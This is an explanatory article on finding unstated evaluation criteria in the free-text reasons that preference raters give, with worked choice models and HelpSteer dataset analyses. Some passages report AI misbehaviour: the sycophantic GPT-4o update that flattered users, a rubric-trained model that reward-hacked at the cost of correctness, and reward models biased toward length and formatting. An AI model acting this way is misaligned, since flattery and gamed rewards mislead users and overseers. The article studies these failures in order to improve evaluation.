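# Discovering unstated evaluation criteria from the reasons raters give for their preferences

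## Preference ratings, fixed lists and written reasons

Human preference data record which of two texts a person liked better. Developers of AI assistants collect them in bulk because nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, but most people can read two answers and pick one. Usually, a rater sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better response. The prompt, the responses and the mark make up a preference pair. Some projects also ask the rater to score each response on a fixed list of qualities that the designers chose in advance, and to give a rationale, which is the reason for the preference, usually in free text.

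Rationales sometimes mention a quality that is not on the list. If that quality also affects which responses people choose, it is an unstated criterion, and scores based on the list will be wrong for some responses because they leave it out. Rationales can suggest such criteria but don't prove that they affected the choice, because people are often wrong about what influenced them, even when they explain it fluently.

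In an invented example, a tenant asks how to get back a deposit that the landlord is keeping over a scratched floor. Response A explains the law, sets out every step, drafts a letter, and assumes the tenant is in the right. Response B explains the same law with fewer steps, and warns that a deep scratch may count as damage, which would let the landlord keep part of the deposit. A rater scores each response from 0 to 4.

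| Quality on the fixed list | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4 | 4 |
| Completeness | 4 | 3 |
| Clarity | 3 | 3 |

A scores one point higher than B on the fixed list, but the rater prefers B and writes: "B is honest with the tenant. A just tells them what they want to hear." The rater found no false statement of law in A, so they did not count this quality, candour, under correctness, though one could argue that it belongs there. A designer who looked only at the scores would not learn that candour came up.

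### What developers do with the ratings

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five raters worked on each task. Each rater scored two responses on five qualities, then chose the better one, marked it as slightly better, better or much better, and wrote a justification. Raters could reject both responses as invalid but could not call a tie.

Such data feed a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and train a reward model on them, and then adjust the language model so that its outputs earn higher rewards. A reward model is a model that predicts human preferences. In the standard version, which Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for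 AI Alignment*, set out, it gives each response a single number $r$, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%. Training adjusts the model until the recorded choices come out as probable as possible.

A reward model of this kind reads the whole text, so it can learn from enough choices to favour candour, even if no one has named it as a criterion. It can also learn to favour length or flattery without anyone noticing. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) trained another kind of reward model, which predicts raters' scores for the criteria on the fixed list. Candour affects that model's predictions only to the extent that it influenced raters' scores for something else, most likely general helpfulness.

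The other main use of criteria is in LLM judges, large language models that score or compare responses, often using a rubric (a written set of criteria). Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) observe in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* that developers now use these judgments both in benchmarks and as training rewards. On all seven rating-scale datasets in their comparison, automated judges agreed with one another more than with the human scores, which may only mean that the human scores are noisy. On six of the seven, though, the LLM judges also gave lower scores on average than people did, which unwritten rating conventions could explain.

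Evaluations that lack a criterion can let a flawed model through, as happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), no deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. The standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on the evaluation and trial results and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

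The damage can be worse in training, because the model moves towards whatever the reward counts and can lose qualities that the reward leaves out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. An LLM judge marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Even when the judge was accurate, evaluators without the rubric preferred the original model, while evaluators with the rubric preferred the trained one. The trained model improved on completeness and on criteria for including particular items, but got worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. All the evaluators were LLMs, so the experiment measures a gap between a rubric and overall judgement but does not show which model people would have preferred.

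### The choice model, with and without the missing criterion

To say exactly what a missing criterion does, one needs a model of how scores turn into a choice. The standard one takes the reward above to be a weighted sum of scores. If response A scores $a_k$ on criterion $k$ and response B scores $b_k$, then

$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_k w_k\,(a_k - b_k).$$

The left side is the log-odds of preferring A, which is zero at even odds and positive when A is more likely to be preferred. Each weight $w_k$ is how much one extra point on criterion $k$ shifts the log-odds. Researchers use logistic regression to estimate the weights from many recorded choices. Weights estimated this way are called revealed weights, while stated weights are the ones people give when asked what matters to them.

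Suppose that correctness has a weight of 1, and completeness and clarity have weights of 0.5 each. Of the two responses about the deposit, A scores one point higher on completeness and the same on the other two criteria, so the log-odds are 0.5 and the model gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. Now suppose that candour also counts, with a weight of 0.8, and that A scores 1 on it and B scores 3. This adds 0.8 × (1 − 3) = −1.6 to the log-odds, which fall to −1.1. A's chance drops to 25%, which makes the rater's choice of B unsurprising.

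The weights given to criteria matter as much as the list itself. In an example from *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), one response offers two travel options with costs and the other gives a single short recommendation. The first response wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights, and another set reverses the result. An LLM judge that receives criteria without weights has to supply its own, and in the same paper GPT-6.1-sol left the premises of its trade-off unstated in 29.8% of the cases where criteria verifiably conflicted. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same written principles in two ways, by giving them to an LLM judge and by taking a majority vote among the principles. The verdicts matched 73% of the time. So if brevity is already on the list, a rater who writes "both are right, but B is shorter"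 has revealed something about its weight rather than a new criterion.

When a researcher fits the model without candour, two things happen to the weights that remain. Part of candour's influence goes to any listed criterion that tends to rise and fall with it. And all the weights shrink, because choices now look more random than they are. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived an approximation that shows both effects. For one listed criterion with true weight $w$ and one missing criterion with true weight $u$, where the differences between responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and have correlation $\rho$, it becomes

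$$\hat{w} \approx \frac{w + \rho u}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,u^2(1-\rho^2)}}.$$

The top of the fraction holds the borrowed influence and the bottom the shrinkage. Some values, worked out from the formula:

| True weight, listed criterion | True weight, missing criterion | Correlation | Estimated weight, listed criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.34 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.92 |
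| 1 | 2 | −0.8 | −0.49 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

If the missing criterion is uncorrelated with the listed ones, the harm is mild. Mood's simulation of this case in *Logistic Regression* estimated a true weight of 1 as 0.84 when the missing weight was 1 and as 0.61 when it was 2, both slightly lower than the formula predicts. The listed weights keep their direction and their sizes relative to each other, but they can't be reliably compared between groups of raters. If correctness has a weight of 0.8 in one group and 0.6 in another, the second group may care just as much about correctness but respond more to an unlisted criterion.

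Correlation between qualities distorts the estimates more, and in no fixed direction. A quality that raters like can appear to be one they dislike (the −0.49 above), and a quality they ignore can receive a sizeable weight (the 0.45). Even a positive correlation can leave the estimate below the true value, as the 0.92 shows. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) makes the same observation about smoking and drinking, where a taste for risk encourages both. The qualities of a text are seldom independent. In HelpSteer2, the scores for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.943, so very little of the data can be used to tell them apart.

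Leaving out a criterion also affects which pairs the model predicts badly. Suppose the responses in two pairs tie on every listed criterion, but A is two points ahead on candour in the first pair and two points behind in the second. Raters choose A about 83% of the time in the first pair and 17% in the second. A model without candour predicts 50% for both, which is right on average but off by about 33 percentage points for each pair. Its errors are concentrated in pairs where candour differs, so a researcher who suspects a missing criterion can look for it among the pairs that the list predicts worst.

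Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two unnamed models, based its ranking on a choice model whose only inputs were the identities of the competing models. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added the length of the answers and counts of headers, bold text and lists. GPT-4o-mini then fell below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Length had the largest effect. Arena later added tone and emoji, and models with a cheerful tone fell in the ranking. Neither analysis could establish that length or cheerfulness itself caused people to vote as they did. A worked explanation, for example, makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and Li and colleagues concluded that they would need randomised trials to separate such effects.

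### Four possibilities for any criterion

A driver is a property of the responses or of the situation that changes which response people choose. A criterion may or may not be a driver, and it may or may not appear in rationales. This gives four cases, illustrated here with the deposit question.

| | Raters mention it | Raters do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| **It drives choices** | Candour tips raters towards B, and they write that it did | Raters lean towards whichever response they read last, and nobody writes that |
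| **It does not drive choices** | Raters praise B's candour, but would have picked B without it | A has "tenancy" where B has "lease", and nobody cares or comments |

The order in which raters read responses may plausibly affect their preferences. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to the order or whether stronger models had happened to write more of the second responses. People are also known to praise a quality that did not affect their choice. Psychologists call this confabulation when people give such a reason without intending to deceive.

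Counting the rationales that mention candour shows how often raters cite it, but not whether it influences their choices. The easiest way to get evidence from the choices themselves is to score many pairs for candour, add the scores to the choice model, and check whether the model predicts more choices correctly on pairs it has not seen. An improvement rules out luck, but candour may only be correlated with a quality still missing from the model. A criterion with no influence on choices can receive a weight of 0.45 for this reason.

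Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which a researcher rewrites response A to admit that the landlord may have a case, changes nothing else, and randomly assigns raters to see the old or new version. If the new version wins more often, candour affects raters' choices, provided the edit did not also make A longer or clearer, which takes some care to ensure. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain why ordinary preference data cannot replace such an experiment. When raters write their own prompts, medical experts will tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Responses with jargon then win more often in the data, and a reward model trained on that data may favour jargon even for people who would hate it.

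### Suggesting a criterion and reporting a cause

Someone who reads "B is honest with the tenant" may want to know whether honesty is worth testing as a criterion, or whether honesty made this rater choose B. These questions are easy to confuse because the same sentence seems to answer both, but they require different evidence.

Whether candour is worth testing depends very little on how well the rater knows their own motives, because the rationale only supplies a hypothesis to test against other people's choices on other pairs. Suppose this rater chose B because it came second, and thought of candour only when the form asked for a reason. The rationale would then be wrong about the cause of the choice. Candour may still predict thousands of other raters' choices, and if an experiment with edited responses also confirms its effect, it belongs on the list. Even a vague hint can be useful,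 as when OpenAI's testers did not name sycophancy but were right that the evaluations were missing something.

Establishing whether the rationale is a true report is much harder. The answer depends on what the rater would have chosen if B had been less candid but otherwise the same, which nobody can observe because the rater has already read the original pair. Experimenters partly get around this by manipulating the cause themselves, so they know what influenced people before asking for their reasons. Even a true report may still be of no use to someone designing a list of criteria, for example if a rater chose B because A reminded them of their old landlord.

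## Reasons written beside five fixed attributes in the HelpSteer datasets

HelpSteer2-Preference suits a search for unstated criteria because the same people scored responses on five fixed attributes, chose which response they preferred and wrote their reasons. The attributes, each scored from 0 to 4, are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, believe HelpSteer2-Preference was the first open general-domain preference dataset with justifications written by people.

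### From raw choices to 7,118 pairs

Raters recorded each choice on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.489, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The weighting counts a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more heavily than one between −1 and 1.

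For each task, Wang and colleagues then kept the three choices closest to one another and discarded the task if those three spanned more than two points. A task with choices of −3, −1, 2 and 3, for example, would be discarded because the closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. This step removed 10% of tasks and raised kappa to 0.843. They then averaged and rounded the three choices and removed the 22% of tasks where the result was zero, which left 7,118 pairs with a kappa of 0.878.

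Agreement was bound to rise, since the filter removes disagreement. Filtering was probably the right decision for training. When the team kept the tasks with wide disagreement and counted every choice, their reward model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.3 on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs where one answer is known to be better. But the filter is less suited to finding new criteria, because it can't distinguish raters who disagree after noticing something the others missed from careless ones, and it discards their reasons along with their choices.

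The helpfulness score may also miss something that affects preferences. Differences in helpfulness correlate closely with preferences (0.90), but when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A missing criterion could explain this, but so could a coarse scale, because two responses can both deserve a 3 when one is a little better. The reasons raters gave for those pairs would be a good place to look for a missing criterion.

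### Three counts of the same reasons

Raters typed their justifications into a free-text box, with very little guidance on form. Justifications averaged four sentences, or about 100 words. In 7.6% of cases, the rater did not write which response was better. Some of these raters listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing the responses, and others declared a tie. Wang and colleagues excluded these cases and kept 24,698 justifications, at most three per task.

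The researchers analysed one justification per task, 6,618 in all, each from a rater whose choice matched the overall result. From the 500 most frequent words, they picked out those that belong to an attribute ("accurate" for correctness, "concise" for verbosity) and counted the justifications that contained at least one. They also gave each justification to an LLM, Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, and asked it yes-or-no questions, such as whether the text discussed correctness or completeness.

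A year later, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published a third count in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They introduced a larger dataset and, for comparison, applied the same word lists to the old justifications.

| Attribute | Keywords, 2024 count | LLM classifier, 2024 | Keywords, 2025 recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0% | 77.5% | 39.2% |
| Correctness | 12.9% | 61.4% | 67.7% |
| Coherence | 3.5% | 30.3% | 66.5% |
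| Complexity | 0.6% | 8.0% | 17.1% |
| Verbosity | 4.0% | 23.6% | 46.5% |

The shares in the first column add up to 32%, so no more than 32% of justifications contained any of the words. Wang and colleagues pointed out that a short word list misses a lot, because a rater can call a response more helpful without using any of the six helpfulness words. They therefore did not conclude that the remaining reasons, about two thirds of the total, lie outside the fixed list, which would have made the dataset a rich source of unstated criteria.

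The recount suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the first count was wrong. Neither paper accounts for the difference, but some innocent explanations can be ruled out:

- **A different sample.** The recount appears to cover all 24,698 justifications rather than 6,618, since the average length it gives (483 characters) is that of the full set. But the justifications in the smaller set are about as long, at 495 characters, and a change of sample would hardly multiply the share for complexity by 28.
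- **A figure per word.** The first column might give the share for an average or typical word instead of the whole list. But if 17.1% of justifications contain at least one of the seven complexity words, the most common of the seven must appear in at least 2.4%, which is four times the reported 0.6%.
- **Only the opening statement.** Justifications usually start with a short verdict, and about half of these verdicts have no "because". But the justifications in the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference are nearly as short as these verdicts, and 39.1% of them contain a coherence word. Even half of that would be far above 3.5%.

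It is also hard to believe that only one in eight 100-word comparisons of two answers contained "correct", "accurate", "information", "missing", "wrong" or any of about fifteen similar words. The data are public, so anyone can check this by recounting. Until someone does, the 32% is poor evidence that raters had many reasons outside the list.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe keyword counting as precise but likely to miss cases, yet the recount finds coherence in more than twice as many justifications as the LLM does. The word list for coherence includes "list", "direct" and "clear", so a justification such as "the prompt asked for a list" is counted as being about coherence when it is about whether the response followed instructions. The LLM's questions are also too broad. One asks about "the helpfulness or understanding" of a response, which nearly every justification for a preference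 would touch on.

The share of reasons that concern coherence is 3.5%, 30% or 67%, depending on who counts and how. The order of the attributes is a little more stable, with complexity last and correctness ahead of coherence in all three counts. None of the counts can reveal a new criterion, because each includes only categories that the researchers already had. To find one, someone would have to read the justifications that fit no category.

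### Did style go unmentioned?

Wang and colleagues also looked for 24 other factors, which Sharma and colleagues had used in 2023 research on sycophancy. The LLM again answered a yes-or-no question about each factor. Eleven of the factors, such as being informative or well written, closely resemble the fixed attributes, and 90.1% of justifications discussed at least one of these eleven. Ten "stylistic" factors concern tone, including friendliness, humour and persuasiveness. They appeared in 5.9% of justifications, and empathy appeared in only 0.5%. The remaining three, which Wang and colleagues called sycophantic, concern agreeing with the user's views or imitating the user's writing style, and they appeared in 1.4%.

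The team concluded that their guidance had kept raters focused on substance. But style may have affected raters' choices without appearing in their reasons.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "stylistic", which here means tone. It excludes layout and length, the kinds of style that changed the Chatbot Arena ranking. Raters did write about both, but the analysis counted formatting words such as "bulleted" and "numbered" towards coherence, and words about length towards verbosity.

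The guidelines make this more awkward. Wang and colleagues told raters to consider four things, in this order:

1. instruction following
2. correctness
3. formatting
4. clarity

Raters were instructed to prefer the better-formatted response if the user had not asked for a format, and they could call it "much better" for a major difference in readability and formatting alone. Formatting was therefore a criterion raters were told to apply, although it was not among the five scored attributes. One sample justification in the guidelines gives "style and formatting" as the reason for preferring a response. A rater who mentions formatting may have been swayed by it, or may mention it because the instructions presented it as a good reason.

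These guidelines similarly treat candour, the unstated criterion in the tenant example, as part of correctness. Raters were to prefer a response that challenges a false premise or expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. A rater who praised response B for warning the tenant could have been following that instruction, and an analyst would probably have classified the reason under correctness.

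Instructions can also explain why raters leave a criterion out of their reasons. Raters who know that their employer wants substance have a reason not to write "this one was friendlier", even if they preferred it for that reason. They also wrote their reasons just after scoring five attributes, so they already had those five terms in mind. Unlike the PRISM dataset, neither HelpSteer dataset records what raters cared about beforehand.

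Reward models trained on the raters' choices provide better evidence about style. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, contains pairs in which one response is correct and the other is wrong. The correct response is longer or has more markdown (headings, bold text and lists) in the easy pairs, while the wrong response does in the hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both.

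| Reward model | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Released with HelpSteer2-Preference | 92.2% | 48.0% |
| Newer base model, trained on HelpSteer2-Preference | 91.0% | 64.5% |
| Same newer base model, trained on multilingual HelpSteer3 data | 86.5% | 80.0% |

On hard pairs, the model that Wang and colleagues released scored slightly below chance. The preference data must be responsible for much of the bias toward long, formatted answers, because the last two models in the table share a base model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, yet differ greatly in how much style lowers their accuracy. The base model could still contribute to the bias.

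As with the Arena votes, that does not prove that raters liked length for its own sake. But the results do show that style tracked the choices closely enough to mislead a model trained on them, which is hard to guess from the 5.9%. The paper's conclusion therefore gives its guidance too much credit on layout and length, although raters did sometimes mention them. These data don't test whether tone and agreement with the user influenced raters who left them out of their reasons. Regressions on other preference data find that raters do reward agreement, so the 1.4% is little reassurance about sycophancy.

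### One or two sentences in HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 samples from more than 6,400 raters, and covers general topics, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. Raters have far less room to explain a choice, typically one or two sentences, or 10 to 50 words. Each justification must open with a set phrase that names the better response, and must avoid vague statements and first-person statements such as "I think that...".

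These rules make the reasons easier to process, but they discourage some of the remarks that could point to a new criterion. For example, "I felt talked down to" breaks the rule against the first person, and "something about the tone is off" is vague. OpenAI's testers made a similarly vague remark about the sycophantic GPT-4o, and it turned out to matter. The new guidelines also rank the five scored attributes, with helpfulness first, and now treat formatting as part of coherence. Raters now have less reason to mention anything not on the list.

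The guidelines define helpfulness as overall quality, including "any other relevant quality consideration not captured yet", and ask raters to explain each helpfulness score separately in 50 to 250 words. These explanations have more room for an unexpected criterion, although raters are not allowed to refer to the other response in them. Some criteria may never come up because the project excludes requests for medical, legal and financial advice, such as the tenant's question about the deposit.

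The short justifications average 215 characters, less than half the length of those in HelpSteer2-Preference. Correctness words appear in 49.4% of them, down from 67.7% in the recount of the older data, and coherence words in 49.5%, down from 66.5%. The proportional drop was larger for complexity words, from 17.1% to 9.2%, and for helpfulness words, from 39.2% to 16.5%. Raters who have to be brief seem to keep their main reason and drop the secondary ones. The two datasets also differ in prompts, raters and instructions, so the length limit may not be the only cause.

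The programming tasks show how instructions can affect both reasons and choices. Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked the raters of code to check that it had enough comments and followed established coding styles. These raters used verbosity words in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general topics, and complexity words in 12.5%, compared with 8.6%. The researchers attribute both differences to the instructions. The preferred responses were also 19.4% longer than the rejected ones in programming, compared with 8.7% for general topics. If the instructions led raters to choose code with more comments, then a rater who cites the comments is repeating an instruction but not confabulating, because the comments did affect the choice.

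Small differences in the data can become large in training. In the English parts of the dataset, preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than rejected ones, even though raters were told to favour the shorter response in a tie. When the team trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct against a reward model based on those parts, Llama's average answer on the Arena Hard benchmark grew from 3,020 to 10,203 characters.

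### Training reward models on reasons

In 2024, Wang and colleagues found that a reward model learned less from raters' reasons and choices together than from the choices alone, although it should learn more if the reasons contain information that the choices lack. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to read a prompt and two responses, write a rater's justification, and then give the verdict.

| Model | RewardBench score |
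|---|---|
| No training on the preference data | 84.0 |
| Trained to write the justification and the verdict | 88.1 |
| Trained to give only the verdict | 90.0 |
| Best standard reward model, which scores each response separately | 93.7 |

A further step, which extrapolates the weights of the standard model beyond where training left them, raised its score to 94.1.

The model that wrote justifications did better than the one that gave only verdicts on the hard chat questions, which resemble the training data most, scoring 82.2 against 80.0. It fell furthest behind on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, scoring 84.9 against 90.9. Some of that gap may reflect formatting rather than judgement. Wang, Zeng and colleagues later stopped using RewardBench partly because its correct and incorrect answers to mathematics questions are formatted differently, which a model can exploit.

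Wang and colleagues suspected that a model learns why one response is better more effectively by working it out for itself than from people's explanations. They also warned that a larger dataset or more structured reasons might change the result. The training method may also have contributed, because the model had to imitate about 100 words of justification for every verdict, so much of the training went into reproducing raters' prose.

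A few months earlier, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, had reported gains from a different method. They trained the assistant directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and added a term for the rationale. For a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$, a rejected response $y_l$ and a rationale $r$, training maximises

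$$\log \sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big) + \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l).$$

$\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ are the changes in the log-probabilities of the two responses due to training, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The first term rewards the model for favouring the preferred response. The second, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards it for assigning a high probability to the rationale given which response was preferred.

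On one dataset, the model trained with rationales needed 3,000 pairs to beat its starting point in about 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4o, while ordinary training needed 9,000. The answers from the model trained with rationales were also less than a fifth as long. The content of the rationales mattered. When Just and colleagues shuffled them so that each belonged to a different pair, the model trained on them won less than 1% of comparisons against the one trained on the original rationales. A model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%.

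Language models wrote all of these rationales after being told which response had won, so the rationales were plausible explanations of the raters' choices rather than reports from the raters themselves. Such rationales can evidently still be useful for training, but they can also introduce new preferences. Just and colleagues noticed that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. Even in their second dataset, where the preferred responses were longer than the rejected ones, the model trained with rationales gave shorter answers than the model trained without them.

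By 2026, researchers had also found a way to use human reasons in training. They let a model write its own analysis and rewarded it for making the same points as the rater, instead of teaching it to copy the rater's text. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the choice alone is a weak signal because, with only two options, a model can often pick the right response for a bad reason. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on HelpSteer3 data, its critique failed to match the human one 26% of the time.

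In their training, a model earns 1 for the correct choice and a bonus if its main points overlap enough with the human critique. It earns nothing for a wrong choice, however good its reasons. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 63.4% with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper gives the first average as 64.8%, which does not match its seven scores.) The gains ranged from 0.4 percentage points on LitBench, a test of creative writing, to 3.2 on RewardBench 2.

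In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 to split HelpSteer3 rationales into separate points. In one of their examples, a user asks for advertisements for a product called "Tips", with a limit of 100 characters. The human expert rejected response A because it left out the product's name, broke the limit and used hashtags, and also noted a fault in response B. OpenAI's o3-mini also rejected A, but its rationale praised B's emoji and labels and included none of the expert's four points. The larger o3's rationale included three.

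The model's training reward multiplies two scores, one for making the correct choice and one for how many of the human raters' reasons it found and how high it ranked them. A correct choice with no matching reason therefore gets zero reward. The model scored 87.1% on RM-Bench and 82.0% on JudgeBench, 3 and 7 percentage points higher than the same training achieved with choices alone.

These results overturn the practical lesson of 2024, though the base models and the amount of data changed along with the method. They are much weaker evidence about whether raters know their own motives. A rater's reason may state a fact about the response, such as that response A exceeds 100 characters. A model that learns to check such limits will judge other pairs better, whether or not the limit decided this rater's choice. RM-Bench and JudgeBench also test mainly whether a judge can tell correct answers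 from incorrect ones, so success on them does not show that the reasons captured matters of taste. Some matters of taste never reached the model of Wang, Liu and colleagues, because GPT-5 was instructed to remove generic subjective statements when it split up the rationales.

Most preference datasets contain no written reasons, which limits where these methods can be used. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict how large the bonus would have been for pairs without a human critique. *EnGRICH* (2026) treats human critiques as a source of criteria that a model can reuse on pairs where only the choice is known. It reports consistent improvements on seven reward-model benchmarks.

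## Turning written explanations into new criteria

To find a new criterion in rationales, a researcher has to build categories from the reasons themselves instead of counting words for known ones. Social scientists do this with interview transcripts in a method called thematic analysis, where they label short passages and then group the labels into themes. For preference data, the work takes five steps:

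1. Split each explanation into single claims.
2. Tie each claim to the passage or behaviour that it is about.
3. Group similar claims, then name and define each group.
4. Set aside the groups that the fixed list already covers.
5. Score new pairs on each remaining candidate and check whether the scores help to predict people's choices.

Suppose the rater in the tenant example had written, "B is honest and gets to the point. A just tells them what they want to hear." "Honest" refers to B's warning about the scratch, and "gets to the point" refers to its shorter list of steps. The complaint about A refers to its assumption that the tenant is in the right. The praise for honesty and the complaint about A both concern candour, so they go in one group. "Gets to the point" goes in another, which the clarity criterion may already cover, so candour is the candidate to test.

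The last two steps work best with data that record the overall choice separately from the scores on the listed criteria. *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab* (Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a suitable set of 1,242 comparisons. Annotators picked the better response on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each judgement. A researcher could start with responses that won overall despite losing on most of the other four criteria. By contrast, the annotators for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) wrote one to three sentences giving only their main reason, so a quality that is usually a secondary reason would rarely appear.

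Sometimes a list of criteria seems to explain nearly all of raters' preferences. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), raters' votes on five qualities of speech predicted their overall choice in 93.0% of comparisons. The paper notes that this does not prove the list is complete. Raters who like one recording may also favor it on every quality, which would hide a missing criterion.

### Finer distinctions within one criterion

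Explanations can also show that one score on the list mixes several complaints. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues, 2023), eight crowdworkers rated answers to questions about news articles, giving five ratings per answer and about 12,600 in total. They judged each answer's completeness by choosing one of four labels (complete, missing minor information, missing major information or missing all) and explained their choice. Agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.328 when the labels are reduced to complete or not).

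For an article about an election in Thailand, the question was how foreign powers were reacting. One rater called the answer complete. Another chose "missing minor", but explained that the answer had attributed a candidate's worries to foreign investors. That is an error rather than an omission, and the study had a separate question for errors, so anyone who saw only the label would misunderstand the rater's objection.

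Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their rubric after collecting the ratings. They read 20 of them and noticed, for example, that "missing minor" often meant an absent name, and that in some "missing major" explanations, raters estimated that half the information was missing. The rubric deducts 5 to 30 points for minor details, at least 40 for a major one, and more than 50 if less than half of the correct information is present. GPT-4 used the article, label and explanation to score each "missing minor" or "missing major" rating from 0 to 100. The researchers did not rescale the other two labels, because their explanations seldom contained finer distinctions. Three experts scored 145 of the ratings by hand with the same rubric. The table gives the average distance from the experts' scores, in points.

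| Method | Missing minor | Missing major | All four labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value for each label (100, 70, 30, 0) | 15.1 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4 without the rubric | 15.6 | 19.8 | 12.9 |
| GPT-4 with the rubric | 7.9 | 14.4 | 8.1 |
| Same, but averaged over each label | 8.7 | 14.1 | 8.4 |

GPT-4 with the rubric came closest to the experts' scores overall, but the individual explanations contributed little to this result. Replacing each score with the average for its label, which discards everything specific to an individual explanation, makes the result only 0.3 points worse. Most of the improvement came from a better value for "missing minor". For "missing major", the fixed value of 30 was closer to the experts' scores than GPT-4's scores were.

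The explanations helped rank answers labeled "missing minor". The rank correlation with the experts was 0.45 with the rubric and 0.05 without it, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. But counting the sentences the rater had marked as missing did about as well, at 0.49. Rescaling left the agreement between raters almost unchanged (0.33 before and 0.32 after). Wadhwa and colleagues were content with that, since they wanted finer scores that preserved real disagreement.

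The experiment shows that designers can write a rubric after reading the explanations, and that a model can then apply it to existing ratings. But the new distinctions all fall within completeness, and nobody tested whether they affect which answer people prefer. The experts and GPT-4 agreed partly because they used the same rubric.

### AutoLibra and feedback on AI agents

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) automated the first three steps for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as browsing websites. Developers often judge agents only on whether they complete the task, so the fixed list of criteria may have a single item. Users gave feedback in 197 sessions of CoGym, where people work alongside an agent, and five of the paper's authors commented on 100 sessions in each of three other settings. Writing a comment took under five minutes.

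GPT-4o split each comment into claims, usually one or two. For each claim it recorded the agent's behaviour, the feedback on it, and whether the feedback was positive or negative. One user praised an agent for a consistent itinerary but complained that it froze in the last couple of minutes, which counts as two claims. o3-mini then sorted the claims into groups. It grouped the complaint about freezing with another user's praise for an agent that had quickly written and run a script, because both concern responsiveness. A standard statistical clustering method had mostly grouped claims by task, which doesn't help to find criteria. Each group became a metric with a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.

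To check the metrics, an LLM judge marked every session as good, bad or not applicable on each one. GPT-4o then matched the good and bad marks with the human claims, positive with positive and negative with negative. This gives two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{human claims that match a mark}}{\text{all human claims}}, \qquad \text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{marks that match no human claim}}{\text{all marks}}.$$

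Zhu and colleagues generated 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics. They chose the least redundant set among those within one percentage point of the best coverage, then repeated the search around that set's size. Coverage levelled off at 6 to 10 metrics. It reached 88% in two web-browsing settings and 60% in Sotopia, a simulation of social situations. Coverage was less than 5% lower on feedback that the models had not seen when they built the metrics.

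Human reviewers checked samples of 40 from each setting. On average they accepted 95% of the split claims, 92% of the judge's marks and 90% of the matches. Nobody directly checked the grouping, which determines what the criteria are, because that would have meant sorting more than 400 claims by hand.

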